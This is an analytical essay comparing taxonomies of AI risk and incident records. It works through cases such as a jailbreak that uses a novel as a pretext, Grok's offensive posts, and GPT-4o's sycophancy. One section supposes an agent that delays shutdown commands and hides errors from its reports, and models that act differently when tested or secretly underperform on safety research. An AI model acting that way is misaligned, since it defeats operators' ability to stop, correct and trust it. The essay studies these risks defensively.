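A user asks a chatbot for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords, and the chatbot refuses. The user then says the email is for a novel about a fraudster, and the chatbot writes it. Getting round the rules is an attack, because the user deliberately makes the system do what its developer tried to prevent. Sending the email to real people is misuse. Each can happen without the other:

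| | The user harms others with the output | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets round the rules | Attack and misuse: the fraudulent email | Attack only: a bored user gets the chatbot to write insults and deletes them |
| The user does not | Misuse only: a polite payment reminder, sent to people who owe nothing | Ordinary use |

Hoffmann lists jailbreaks under attacks and adds that attacks can enable misuse. Lin and colleagues also treat jailbreaks as a security problem, but they place misuse where safety and security overlap. They use "misuse" more broadly, to include a user who relies in good faith on a chatbot's false medical advice. In the fourfold scheme, that case would be a functional failure because the user meant no harm.

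Developers can make jailbreaks harder by training the model to recognise invented novels and similar pretexts, but this does not help with the payment reminder, which looks innocent. Hoffmann notes that a safeguard strict enough to stop a model from writing fraudulent emails will probably stop it from writing other emails too. To counter misuse, a company has to look at what people do with the output, for example by investigating an account that produces thousands of reminders a day. The law may also treat jailbreaks and misuse differently. The cybersecurity duties in Article 15(5) of the AI Act concern unauthorised third parties, and it is unclear whether that includes a paying customer who jailbreaks the product.

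In some cases the procedure leads to a different label from Hoffmann's. TikTok sometimes removes a video automatically when enough users report it, whether or not it breaks the rules. Trolls coordinated their reports to silence creators from minority groups. Penalties also become harsher the more often people report a creator, even if TikTok later finds the videos acceptable. Hoffmann calls this misuse because the trolls used a function that is open to everyone. But they also deliberately interfered with the moderation system's data by sending false reports to make it remove acceptable videos, so under the procedure this is an attack. That label also suggests a better remedy, which is to give less weight to reports from accounts that act together.

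### Two explanations for Grok's offensive posts

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball or video games. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review.

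An employee who secretly alters a chatbot to make it misbehave is an inside attacker, but "unauthorised" only means that nobody approved the change. The employee's motive is unknown, and they may have expected the company to agree with the new answer. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who got the "white genocide" answer when she asked about a photo from a dog show, suspected that someone had written the answer in on purpose but made a mistake that caused it to appear far too often. If so, the case combines a deliberate bad decision with an accident.

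In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People have explained this in three ways, each of which leads to a different label:

- NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. If xAI added this deliberately and did not foresee the result, the posts look like a side effect. They could also count as a functional failure, because praise for Hitler is not a well-substantiated claim.
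- xAI blamed faulty code. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said an update had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it replied to and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. On this account, the posts were a functional failure.
- Musk said Grok had been too compliant with its users, some of whom were neo-Nazis goading it. Their part was an attack, but Grok also produced some of the posts without such prompting.

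All three may be partly right. xAI says it found the responsible instructions through experiments that included removing parts and observing what changed. This is a good method, but nobody outside the company could repeat the experiments on the system as it was that day.

After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, and it published the instructions so that others could check them. xAI said the July instructions came in through an update to other code, which a rule about editing the instructions might not cover. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), American lawmakers asked which checks xAI had introduced after May, and whether its tests before either update had shown signs of antisemitism. A company can add such checks and tests without knowing anyone's motive. It can also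 limit the damage from either a hostile employee or a faulty update by continuously sampling its chatbot's public answers and stopping the chatbot when they go badly wrong.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

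OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation of the model's sycophancy. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. An analysis that examines one component at a time would miss a fault like this.

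The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery, so the update was a functional failure. Without that rule, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong with the product, because the small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it. OpenAI released it largely for that reason, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. If a chatbot is designed to please its users and harms some of them in the process, the harm is a side effect.

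The written rule did little before the release because OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery. OpenAI has since said it would add one, and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user figures look good. Such a test works for flattery because testers can recognise it in a single answer. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, so OpenAI would have to detect it like any other side effect, by comparing how people fare with and without the update.

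Some safety engineers might not have regarded flattery as a safety problem. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers once applied "safety" mainly to death, injury, and damage to property or the environment, while in AI the term now also covers milder harms, including harms to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this is progress. The scope of "safety" mattered in practice at OpenAI, where the safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

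### The reviewers who went along

Many immigrants to the United Kingdom had to prove their knowledge of English by taking a test that the organisation ETS ran. To catch people who sat the test for others, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Hoffmann reports that over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed. It declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. The government cancelled the visas of people with invalid results and began to deport them.

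A flag that appears on 97% of recordings carries almost no information, however good the software is at catching cheats:

*P*(cheated | flagged) = *P*(flagged | cheated) · *P*(cheated) / *P*(flagged) ≤ *P*(cheated) / 0.97

If 20% of the test-takers had cheated, a flag could raise the probability that a particular person had cheated from 20% to at most 20.6%. The reviewers should have relied on what they heard and given the flag almost no weight.

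Unless nearly everyone cheated, the voice software had a functional failure. How to classify the reviewers' deference to it depends on what counts as the system, which is the first step of the procedure. If the system is the software alone, their deference is a side effect of introducing it, like the hospital nurses' lost habit of checking quiet patients. If the system includes the reviewers, as the rule about two members of staff suggests, the whole system failed, partly because they deferred. Hoffmann avoids this choice by treating failures of human oversight as a separate way AI leads to harm.

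Including the reviewers in the system obscures the fact that better software would not have stopped them from deferring to it. Hoffmann thinks they probably deferred because people tend to consider a machine's output more objective than it is and to stay close to the first answer they see. ETS could have had reviewers judge each recording before they saw the flag. It could also have mixed in recordings it knew to be genuine and counted how many the reviewers rejected. The 97% figure was itself a warning, which anyone who added up the flags would have noticed.

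Some overseers defer to a system for good reasons. NarxCare gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors are free to disagree with the score, but in some states the police can see the prescription data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licence follow the score, and patients with severe pain go without medicine. Teaching these doctors about bias would change little, because overriding the score exposes them to prosecution.

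Some human overseers have no time to overrule the system. American road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in a second. Blaming the driver for such a crash would mistake a design fault for a failure of oversight.

### A model that pursues an aim its developers did not intend

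Suppose a company trains an AI agent to manage its computers and rewards it for keeping as many jobs running as possible. The agent becomes very good at this, but because jobs stop whenever the operators shut it down for maintenance, it also learns to delay shutdown commands and to leave errors that would prompt a shutdown out of its reports. No outsider has tampered with the agent, and the company's performance figures are its best ever.

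Such a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues an aim its developers did not intend. "Aim" here means only that the model's behaviour keeps leading to the same outcome when circumstances change, and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. A milder example is the model that cheated on programming tasks in the study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues.

Under the procedure, the agent's behaviour is not an attack, because nobody interfered. If the specification is only to keep jobs running, the agent met it and the delayed shutdowns are a side effect. If the specification also includes the unwritten requirement that operators can switch the agent off, the delays are a functional failure. The second reading is better, because no operator would accept the first if asked, just as no designer wants the robot to break the vase. But that reading puts the agent's behaviour in the same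 category as a cracked solder joint in a camera, even though the agent, unlike the joint, conceals the problem from people who look for it.

Major reports disagree about where loss of control and misalignment belong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, under malfunctions. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper puts misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, in a separate class from honest mistakes. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives with software bugs and specification errors as matters of safety, because no malicious person is involved.

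The best argument for the view of Bengio and colleagues concerns responsibility. A misaligned aim comes from training that the developer designed and that only the developer can change. A separate class for misaligned aims could suggest that the AI itself is to blame, and a company should not be able to defend itself in court by saying that its own product attacked it.

People test for functional failures by sampling the inputs that a system will meet and assuming that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail for a model whose behaviour depends on whether it appears to be under test, which is the argument for a separate class.

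Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 5% of tasks that look like real use, and never in tasks that look like a test. If one in 100 tests looks like real use, testers who run 3,000 tests can expect 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.5 harmful actions, and there is a 22% chance that they see none. By the rule of three, a clean result would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the true rate in use would be one in 20. At 100,000 tasks a day, the model would take about 5,000 harmful actions a day, when the test result suggested at most 100.

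A misaligned model could also cause harm by doing worse work than it can on some tasks, such as safety research, without saying so. Testers who look only for harmful actions would miss this.

A misaligned model therefore has the cause of a functional failure and some of the properties of an attack:

| | Ordinary functional failure | Attack | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harmful behaviour come from? | Design, training or a broken part | A hostile person | Training |
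| Do random tests reveal how common it is? | Yes, if they resemble real use | No, because the attacker chooses the input | Not if the model behaves differently in tests |
| Does a second copy of the model help as a check? | A little, if its mistakes differ | Hardly, because the same input often fools both | Perhaps not at all, because it may have the same aim |
| Who can remove the cause? | The developer | The police, or nobody | The developer, if anyone knows how |

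It makes sense to record misalignment as a functional failure, so that responsibility stays with the developer, but to protect against it with security methods. The company in the example could give its agent few powers and have separate software carry out shutdowns, so that the agent cannot delay them. It could also take its error reports directly from the computers instead of from the agent. A bank uses the same measures against a dishonest employee, and they do not depend on knowing the agent's aim.

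A separate class for misalignment would be hard to apply because outsiders often can't tell whether a case belongs in it. When Replit's coding agent produced its false message about the deleted database, it may have been hiding what it had done, or it may have generated a plausible but false sentence. To decide whether a system acted "knowingly", investigators would need to understand its inner workings much better than they usually do. Many cases recorded as misalignment would therefore also be recorded as opacity.

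Testers can get some evidence without settling what a model knows by giving it 1,000 similar tasks, half of them with obvious signs of monitoring, and comparing its behaviour. Suppose it takes a harmful action in 15 of the 500 tasks without such signs and in none of the others. If monitoring made no difference, all 15 harmful actions would occur in the tasks without signs only about once in 33,000 such experiments. Finding no difference is less informative, because a capable model may recognise both halves as a test.

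Fearnley and Habli give a historical reason for the confusion. Safety engineers developed their methods on systems with fixed rules and known limits, such as nuclear plants, where a failure meant something had stopped working properly. As AI researchers began to worry about systems that could threaten humanity's survival, they called this new problem "safety" too. The word now covers both bugs and misalignment, although a method that finds one may miss the other.

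### Degrees of intent

The procedure asks whether someone interfered deliberately and whether the system worked as intended. These questions may not have yes-or-no answers because, as Hoffmann acknowledges, intent is a spectrum. Negligence and recklessness fall between harm that nobody could have foreseen and harm that somebody wanted. A company is negligent if it never considered the consequences, and reckless if it ignored consequences that were easy to foresee.

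Two cases from online shopping show how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a harm was intended. Hoffmann considers it unintended that Amazon's search engine favoured products with misinformation about vaccines. The marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India faced accusations of rigging their rankings to favour their own products, which would be harm by design. In both cases a customer sees the wrong product at the top of a list, and only the companies' internal records could show why.

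Intent can also change while the system stays the same. If a company receives complaints for two years about a scheduling program like the one at Starbucks and changes nothing, the employees' hardship may have begun as an oversight, but the company is now willing to let it continue.

Hoffmann assumes that a harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable for someone who counts incidents from news reports and would otherwise have to guess at motives. It is the wrong assumption for the bank with the corrupted records, which has more to lose from overlooking a fraudster than from suspecting a clerk. It would also be a bad assumption for a regulator, because companies that keep no records of their decisions would benefit most from it.

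Whether a system worked "as intended" also depends on whose intention is meant. In May 2025 Grok may have done roughly what one employee intended and the opposite of what xAI says it wanted. The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased its users but broke its developer's rules. The health-care algorithm predicted costs, as its manufacturer had trained it to do, but it did not work for a hospital that bought it to find its sickest patients. Whether the manufacturer has to replace it for free depends on whether the contract promised to predict costs or to find the sickest patients.

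## Other ways to divide AI risks, and what incident records show

Many researchers and institutions have divided AI risks by criteria other than intent and specification. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 frameworks, nearly all from after 2020, which together list 1,725 risks. They sorted the risks into 24 types and found that the average framework covered only eight. Three tests help to compare such schemes: whether the classes overlap, whether they cover every risk, and whether they lead people to act differently.

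### Risks that no single person or system causes

In 2019, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm. They added a third, "structural" perspective, which concerns the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that needless braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The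 crash was a functional failure, but that label leaves out the pressure on the engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would add regulation and liability rules that bind every competitor.

AI can also change the conditions under which people make decisions. If one country uses AI to track another's missiles and submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so may strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if every AI system works and nobody misuses one. Under the fourfold scheme, this would be a side effect, but someone assessing only the tracking system would probably miss it.

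In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a risk structural when the harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

The test excludes some harms that come from an interaction. If one of two competing German petrol stations had gone without pricing software, margins would probably have stayed low, so that harm fails the test. Dependence on a few suppliers fits the test better. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that generative AI relies on a few providers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). If 40 banks use the same provider and one bank leaves,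 an outage at the provider would still affect the other 39.

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. By "systemic" they mean risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI, such as job losses or a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. The EU's AI Act uses the same word for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

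Both of these newer schemes have gaps. Bengio and colleagues cover only emerging risks of general-purpose AI and leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which their 2025 edition included. Under malicious use, they discuss what people do with AI, but none of their eight risk headings is about attacks on AI systems. The adversary in Shah and colleagues' misuse class is the user. A garage that hides instructions in a repair bill is not the user of the insurer's system, so its attack has no obvious place in their scheme.

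Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas of risk are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They chose the areas because each needs different safeguards. Their paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely, and structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that one developer can't create.

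### Schemes for sorting risks and planning tests

Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of these three questions can also be answered "other", which gives 27 possible combinations. A risk gets exactly one answer to each question, so the combinations can't overlap.

Classifying risks by who or what caused them, whether they were intentional and when they arose can group very different risks together. Tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing customer data is an attack, and using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters is misuse, but both are human-caused, intentional and after deployment. A detector that misses pedestrians and a scheduling program that disrupts employees' lives can both count as AI-caused, unintentional and after deployment. Timing does add a distinction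 that the four kinds lack. Poisoned training data and a manipulated photograph are both attacks, but a developer has to look for the poisoned data before release.

The 24 types form a second scheme, which sorts risks by the harm they do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate these types for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The types overlap. For example, Saeri, Graham and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The repository puts such a risk in whichever class seems most relevant, so that it isn't counted twice.

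Hoffmann sorts incidents by six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). This classification includes misuse and harm by design, which the fourfold scheme leaves out, and distinguishes a reviewer's carelessness from a fault in the program.

*AI Risks Taxonomy*, a brief by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, similarly divides the risks of the technology itself into safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction. The last class includes incidents in the early 2000s in which the US Army's Patriot missile system hit friendly forces. Puscas attributes them to operators who trusted the system too much and to poorly designed displays, rather than to a technical failure.

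Eticas is a company that audits AI systems, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides risks by how auditors would assess them. It splits a risk in two if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. It separates attacks from failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

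Their main example of the separation in practice uses published test results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model people's email addresses and then asked for them. The model revealed none when the testers simply asked. After one example of a model giving an address away, it did so in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. The average across the three conditions is 45%, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model by its worst result. This suits an attack, because the average would hide how easily the protection fails.

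The company has published its full grading rules for this one risk but keeps most of the others private, so outsiders can't yet check whether the method works as well for other risks. It also puts attacks and misuse in the same top-level category, although it separates them one level down.

| Scheme | Sorts by | What it adds to the four kinds | What it misses or merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, misuse or structure | The pressures behind a failure | Attacks have no class of their own |
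| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunction or widespread use | Misuse, and effects on society as a whole | Attacks on AI systems, bias, privacy |
| Shah and colleagues | Who, if anyone, means harm | Misuse, and a separate class for misalignment | Attacks by outsiders on the user |
| Slattery and colleagues | Actor, intent and timing | When a risk arises | The difference between functional failures and side effects |
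| Hoffmann | How the harm came about | Harm by design, misuse, failed oversight | Opacity, gradual harm |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | How an auditor would test for it | Privacy and governance as separate classes | A single class for side effects |

### Why opacity is rarely a class of its own

The Eticas scheme is the only one in the table with a top-level class for opacity, which it calls "Transparency and Explainability". Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention opaque systems under accidents, because engineers find it hard to predict how such systems will fail. Bengio and colleagues list poor understanding of models' inner workings as one of the difficulties of managing risk. Shah and colleagues discuss interpretability, the study of those inner workings, as a way to strengthen other safeguards. Slattery and colleagues make lack of transparency one of their 24 types.

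Most of these schemes sort risks by their causes or by the harm they do. Opacity usually hides a cause, so a class for it would overlap with all the others. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who wants to total the harm AI does without double counting.

An auditor has different reasons for treating opacity as a separate class. Testing whether a bank can explain its refusals takes different methods from testing whether the refusals are correct. The AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation, so an audit that leaves out opacity could fail to check whether a legal duty is met. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite that right as one of the main grounds for the class.

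Researchers who derive their risk categories from incidents are especially unlikely to include opacity. Incident reports describe events, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest, and being unable to find out why a system did something is rarely an event.

### What CSET found in 200 incidents

Hoffmann's six mechanisms come from work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Its researchers studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and traced the steps from the use of a system to the harm. They counted a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the damage. The mechanisms are patterns that recurred in these cases.

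The cases were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore checked the mechanisms on 200 incidents drawn at random:

- AI failure played a part in 89 incidents, or 44.5%, more than any other mechanism. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%.
- In 48 incidents, or 24%, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one.
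- The counts for all the mechanisms add up to more than 200, because several can contribute to one incident.

The remaining 111 incidents involved no AI failure, even on Hoffmann's broad definition, so better accuracy testing would have done little to prevent them. The 89 that did involve an AI failure don't all have a single cause, since a system can make a mistake that a human reviewer then fails to catch.

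The 48 undecided incidents matter because the remedies differ. Suppose someone publishes fake nude pictures of a classmate. If the pictures came from an app made for that purpose, a government can ban the app. If they came from a general image generator, its developer can block such requests and close the user's account. A journalist who sees only the pictures usually can't find out which kind of tool made them.

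CSET's scheme has no class for opacity, but Hoffmann could not determine the cause in almost a quarter of the sample for lack of information about the system. The police or the developer might have known what Hoffmann could not learn from news reports, so this share does not measure how many AI systems are opaque to the people who need to understand them.

### What press reports leave out

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, who prefer striking events and subjects that people are already discussing. Hoffmann suspects that it therefore contains too few cases of integration harm compared with misuse. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be:

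| | Harmful cases in a year | Share that reaches the press | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional failures | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Misuse | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Side effects | 400 | 1% | 4 |

Side effects make up 40% of the harmful cases here but 4% of the database, while misuse makes up 10% of the cases and 43% of the database. A larger sample from the same database would not correct this difference. To correct it, researchers would need to know how likely each kind of case is to reach the press, which nobody has measured well.

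Some side effects never become incidents. Hoffmann gives the examples of students who rely too much on AI and of AI companions that affect people's relationships. Evidence for such effects has to come from experiments and statistics. The World Internet Conference describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. Those students did better in practice. Once they lost the tutor, however, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never had AI, a difference that a journalist following one student could not have noticed.

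Employment figures are harder to interpret. The same publication cites a Bank of Korea study that found the number of employed South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Of the lost jobs, 268,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI. The study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, so these losses can't be entered in a database as harm from AI.

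Incident records miss cases of opacity for another reason. A woman who is refused a loan without an explanation may never learn that anything went wrong. If she complains and nobody can find the cause, a reporter will describe only the visible outcome, the refusal. The records probably undercount attacks too, because a company that has quietly repaired the damage gains little by announcing it.

Newer counts are larger but don't show which causes are most common. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and sorts news reports about AI incidents and hazards. According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 6,900. The monitor's labels describe the harm, for example to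 people's rights, safety or property, so they don't show whether attacks have grown faster than functional failures. More press coverage or a change in how the monitor collects reports could also raise the total without any rise in harm.

The World Internet Conference rates the current harm from social and structural risks as "limited", based partly on incident records. It also acknowledges that these risks tend to build up gradually instead of appearing in single incidents. Incident records would therefore likely show few cases whether the harm is small or large.

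### Do independent coders agree?

A count by cause is only useful if two people who read the same report would usually give it the same label. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

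Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how people responded to AI incidents. They agreed in 97% of records on whether the response included protections against conflicts of interest. But they almost always answered no, so chance alone would have produced 96.4% agreement, and kappa was only 0.17. They also agreed in about 97% of records on whether the response included an investigation, but they answered yes to this question much more often, and kappa was 0.88.

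Coders can agree well on causes when they know what happened inside the system. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 breakdowns of live AI services into four causes, including infrastructure failures and wrong model settings. A second round of labelling on 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1). The engineers had first tested their labelling rules on a pilot sample and revised them where their labels differed. All four causes were technical or operational, so the engineers did not have to judge whether anyone meant harm.

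*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts 20 incidents into six classes. Its author and a second annotator agreed on every incident, which gives a kappa of 1, but with so few incidents this is weaker evidence than the score suggests. Two people who disagree on 14% of incidents in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The second annotator also found four of the incidents ambiguous. In two of these, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the cause belonged to one class and the consequence to another. Both annotators classified them by consequence, so they agreed even though the classes overlapped.

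Agreement was lower in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), where three people tagged five AI security incidents. Their sets of tags overlapped by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed most on the type of harm, and two of the three had much less experience with that subject. ChatGPT's tags overlapped with the human coders' tags by about 0.55.

Nobody has tested the fourfold scheme in this way, and its question about intent is likely to be the hardest to answer. Slattery and colleagues coded about 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They coded the other 30% or so as "other" because the description left the intent unclear or covered both. The share coded "other" was lower for the actor (21%) and the timing (25%). The experts who wrote these descriptions could have stated the intent, but someone reporting an incident may have no way to learn it.

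The figures don't match the four kinds of risk exactly, because Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which includes harm that a company foresees but doesn't want. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels.

A rough calculation still shows how much unclear intent could reduce agreement between coders. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 200 incidents was deliberate, and 60 of the reports give no indication. If the coders must answer yes or no, they will agree on about half of those 60 by chance. Even if they agree on all the others, that makes 170 agreements out of 200, or 85%. With yes and no equally common, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7. If they may answer "unknown", they can agree on most of the 60 as well. This is a practical reason to record opacity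 whenever a cause can't be established.

Expert rankings of AI risks can also differ from rankings based on incident records. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, has experts rank the main security risks of applications that use language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares their ranking with one derived from incidents. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so it may be no better than chance. Three of the 20 risks could not be measured from incident data. The experts may have misjudged the risks, or the records may be missing many of the incidents that experts worry about.

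### Overlap, coverage and action

Only the scheme based on actor, intent and timing avoids overlap completely, and it does so by putting about 30% of risks under "other" for intent. In the fourfold scheme, a cause can be only one of an attack, a functional failure or a side effect, provided people first agree on the system and its specification. Opacity can accompany any of them. An incident with several causes needs several labels under any scheme, as Hoffmann's counts show.

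None of the schemes covers everything. The four kinds leave out harm by design and misuse, and they are weak on structural risk because each applies to one system at a time. With pricing software, for example, a competition authority has to look at the whole market and at what the owners gain from using the software.

The fourfold scheme does best on the third test, because each kind of risk needs its own method of assessment, from trying to break the system to comparing people's lives with and without it. Eticas's rule for splitting risks separates attacks from failures in much the same way. Shah and colleagues also group risks by remedy, but their classes suit a developer of very capable models better than a bank that has bought a scoring program.

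Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy can serve researchers, developers, policymakers and auditors equally well. Incident databases can avoid choosing one by separately recording who did what, what the system was supposed to do, which version was running, and what remains unknown. Anyone can then sort the cases by the taxonomy that suits their purpose. Companies hold much of this information, so Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

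## A hospital warning system assessed for all four risks

Suppose the hospital with the ward alarms had assessed its warning system before relying on it everywhere. The hospital has 20 general wards, and all figures in this example are invented. The specification requires an alarm at least six hours before an adult needs intensive care, in at least eight cases out of ten.

The hospital makes four separate assessments and compares the results at the end. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar order for six qualities of an AI application, including reliability and transparency. Separate assessments keep a good result on one quality from hiding a bad result on another.

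| Kind of risk | Question | Who answers it | Result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional failure | Does the system warn in time? | Doctors and a statistician | Pass overall, fail for patients on beta-blockers | A lower alarm threshold for these patients |
| Attack | Can someone make it stay silent? | Outside security testers | Fail | Authentication codes on all readings |
| Side effect | What changes for patients and nurses? | Nursing researchers | Fail | Fixed rounds, whatever the score |
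| Opacity | Can anyone find out why an alarm sounded? | An outside doctor | Fail | Complete logs, and reasons on the screen |

### The evidence behind each result

To test for functional failures, the system scores every patient for three months while nobody on the wards sees the results. In that time 200 patients need intensive care. The system would have given a timely alarm for 172 of them, or 86%, with a margin of error from about 81% to 91%. It therefore meets its specification. The statistician then separates the patients by medication:

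| Patients who needed intensive care | Number | Timely alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On beta-blockers | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All others | 160 | 148 | 92.5% |
| Total | 200 | 172 | 86% |

The system misses two in five patients on beta-blockers and still passes, because the specification only requires it to catch eight in ten adults overall. The hospital changes the specification to require that rate for every large group of patients. Until the supplier retrains the model, patients on beta-blockers get a lower alarm threshold.

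The security testers begin with a threat model that includes a visitor with a laptop. On their first day, they plug a laptop into a network socket in a waiting room and send 50 false oxygen readings for a test patient. The system accepts all 50 and records an oxygen level of 97% while the bedside monitor shows 84%. The three-month trial could not have revealed this weakness because nobody tampered with the readings during it. To prevent such attacks, each monitor will attach a message authentication code to its readings. The gateway, a computer that passes readings from the monitors to the warning system, will reject any reading with a wrong code.

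Side effects appear only in use, so the hospital switches the alarms on in ten wards, picked at random, while the other ten wait. Six months later the researchers count how often nurses visit patients who have had no alarm:

| Visits per patient in a 12-hour shift | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with alarms | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Wards without alarms | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |

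Each quiet patient gets an estimated 1.3 fewer visits per shift because of the alarms. The nurses have also become slower to respond to alarms. They reached the patient within 15 minutes after 95% of alarms in the first month and after 70% in the sixth. This is alarm fatigue, in which people stop hurrying because most alarms are false. In the three-month trial, only 172 of 1,720 alarms came before a real emergency.

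Alarm fatigue does not change the system's accuracy, but it reduces the number of patients who get prompt help. If nurses respond to true and false alarms alike, the share of patients who get both a timely alarm and a prompt visit falls from 0.86 × 0.95, or 82%, to 0.86 × 0.70, or 60%. If the specification had limited false alarms, this would have been a functional failure. An impact assessment before the purchase might have predicted it.

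To test for opacity, an outside doctor picks 20 past alarms at random and tries to reproduce each score from the hospital's records. She succeeds with nine. For the other 11, either nobody had logged the software version or the system had already overwritten the readings. The hospital will now log the inputs and software version behind every score, and the screen will show which readings contributed most. The AI Act gives patients no right to an explanation in this case, so the hospital adds a clause to the contract requiring the supplier to explain alarms.

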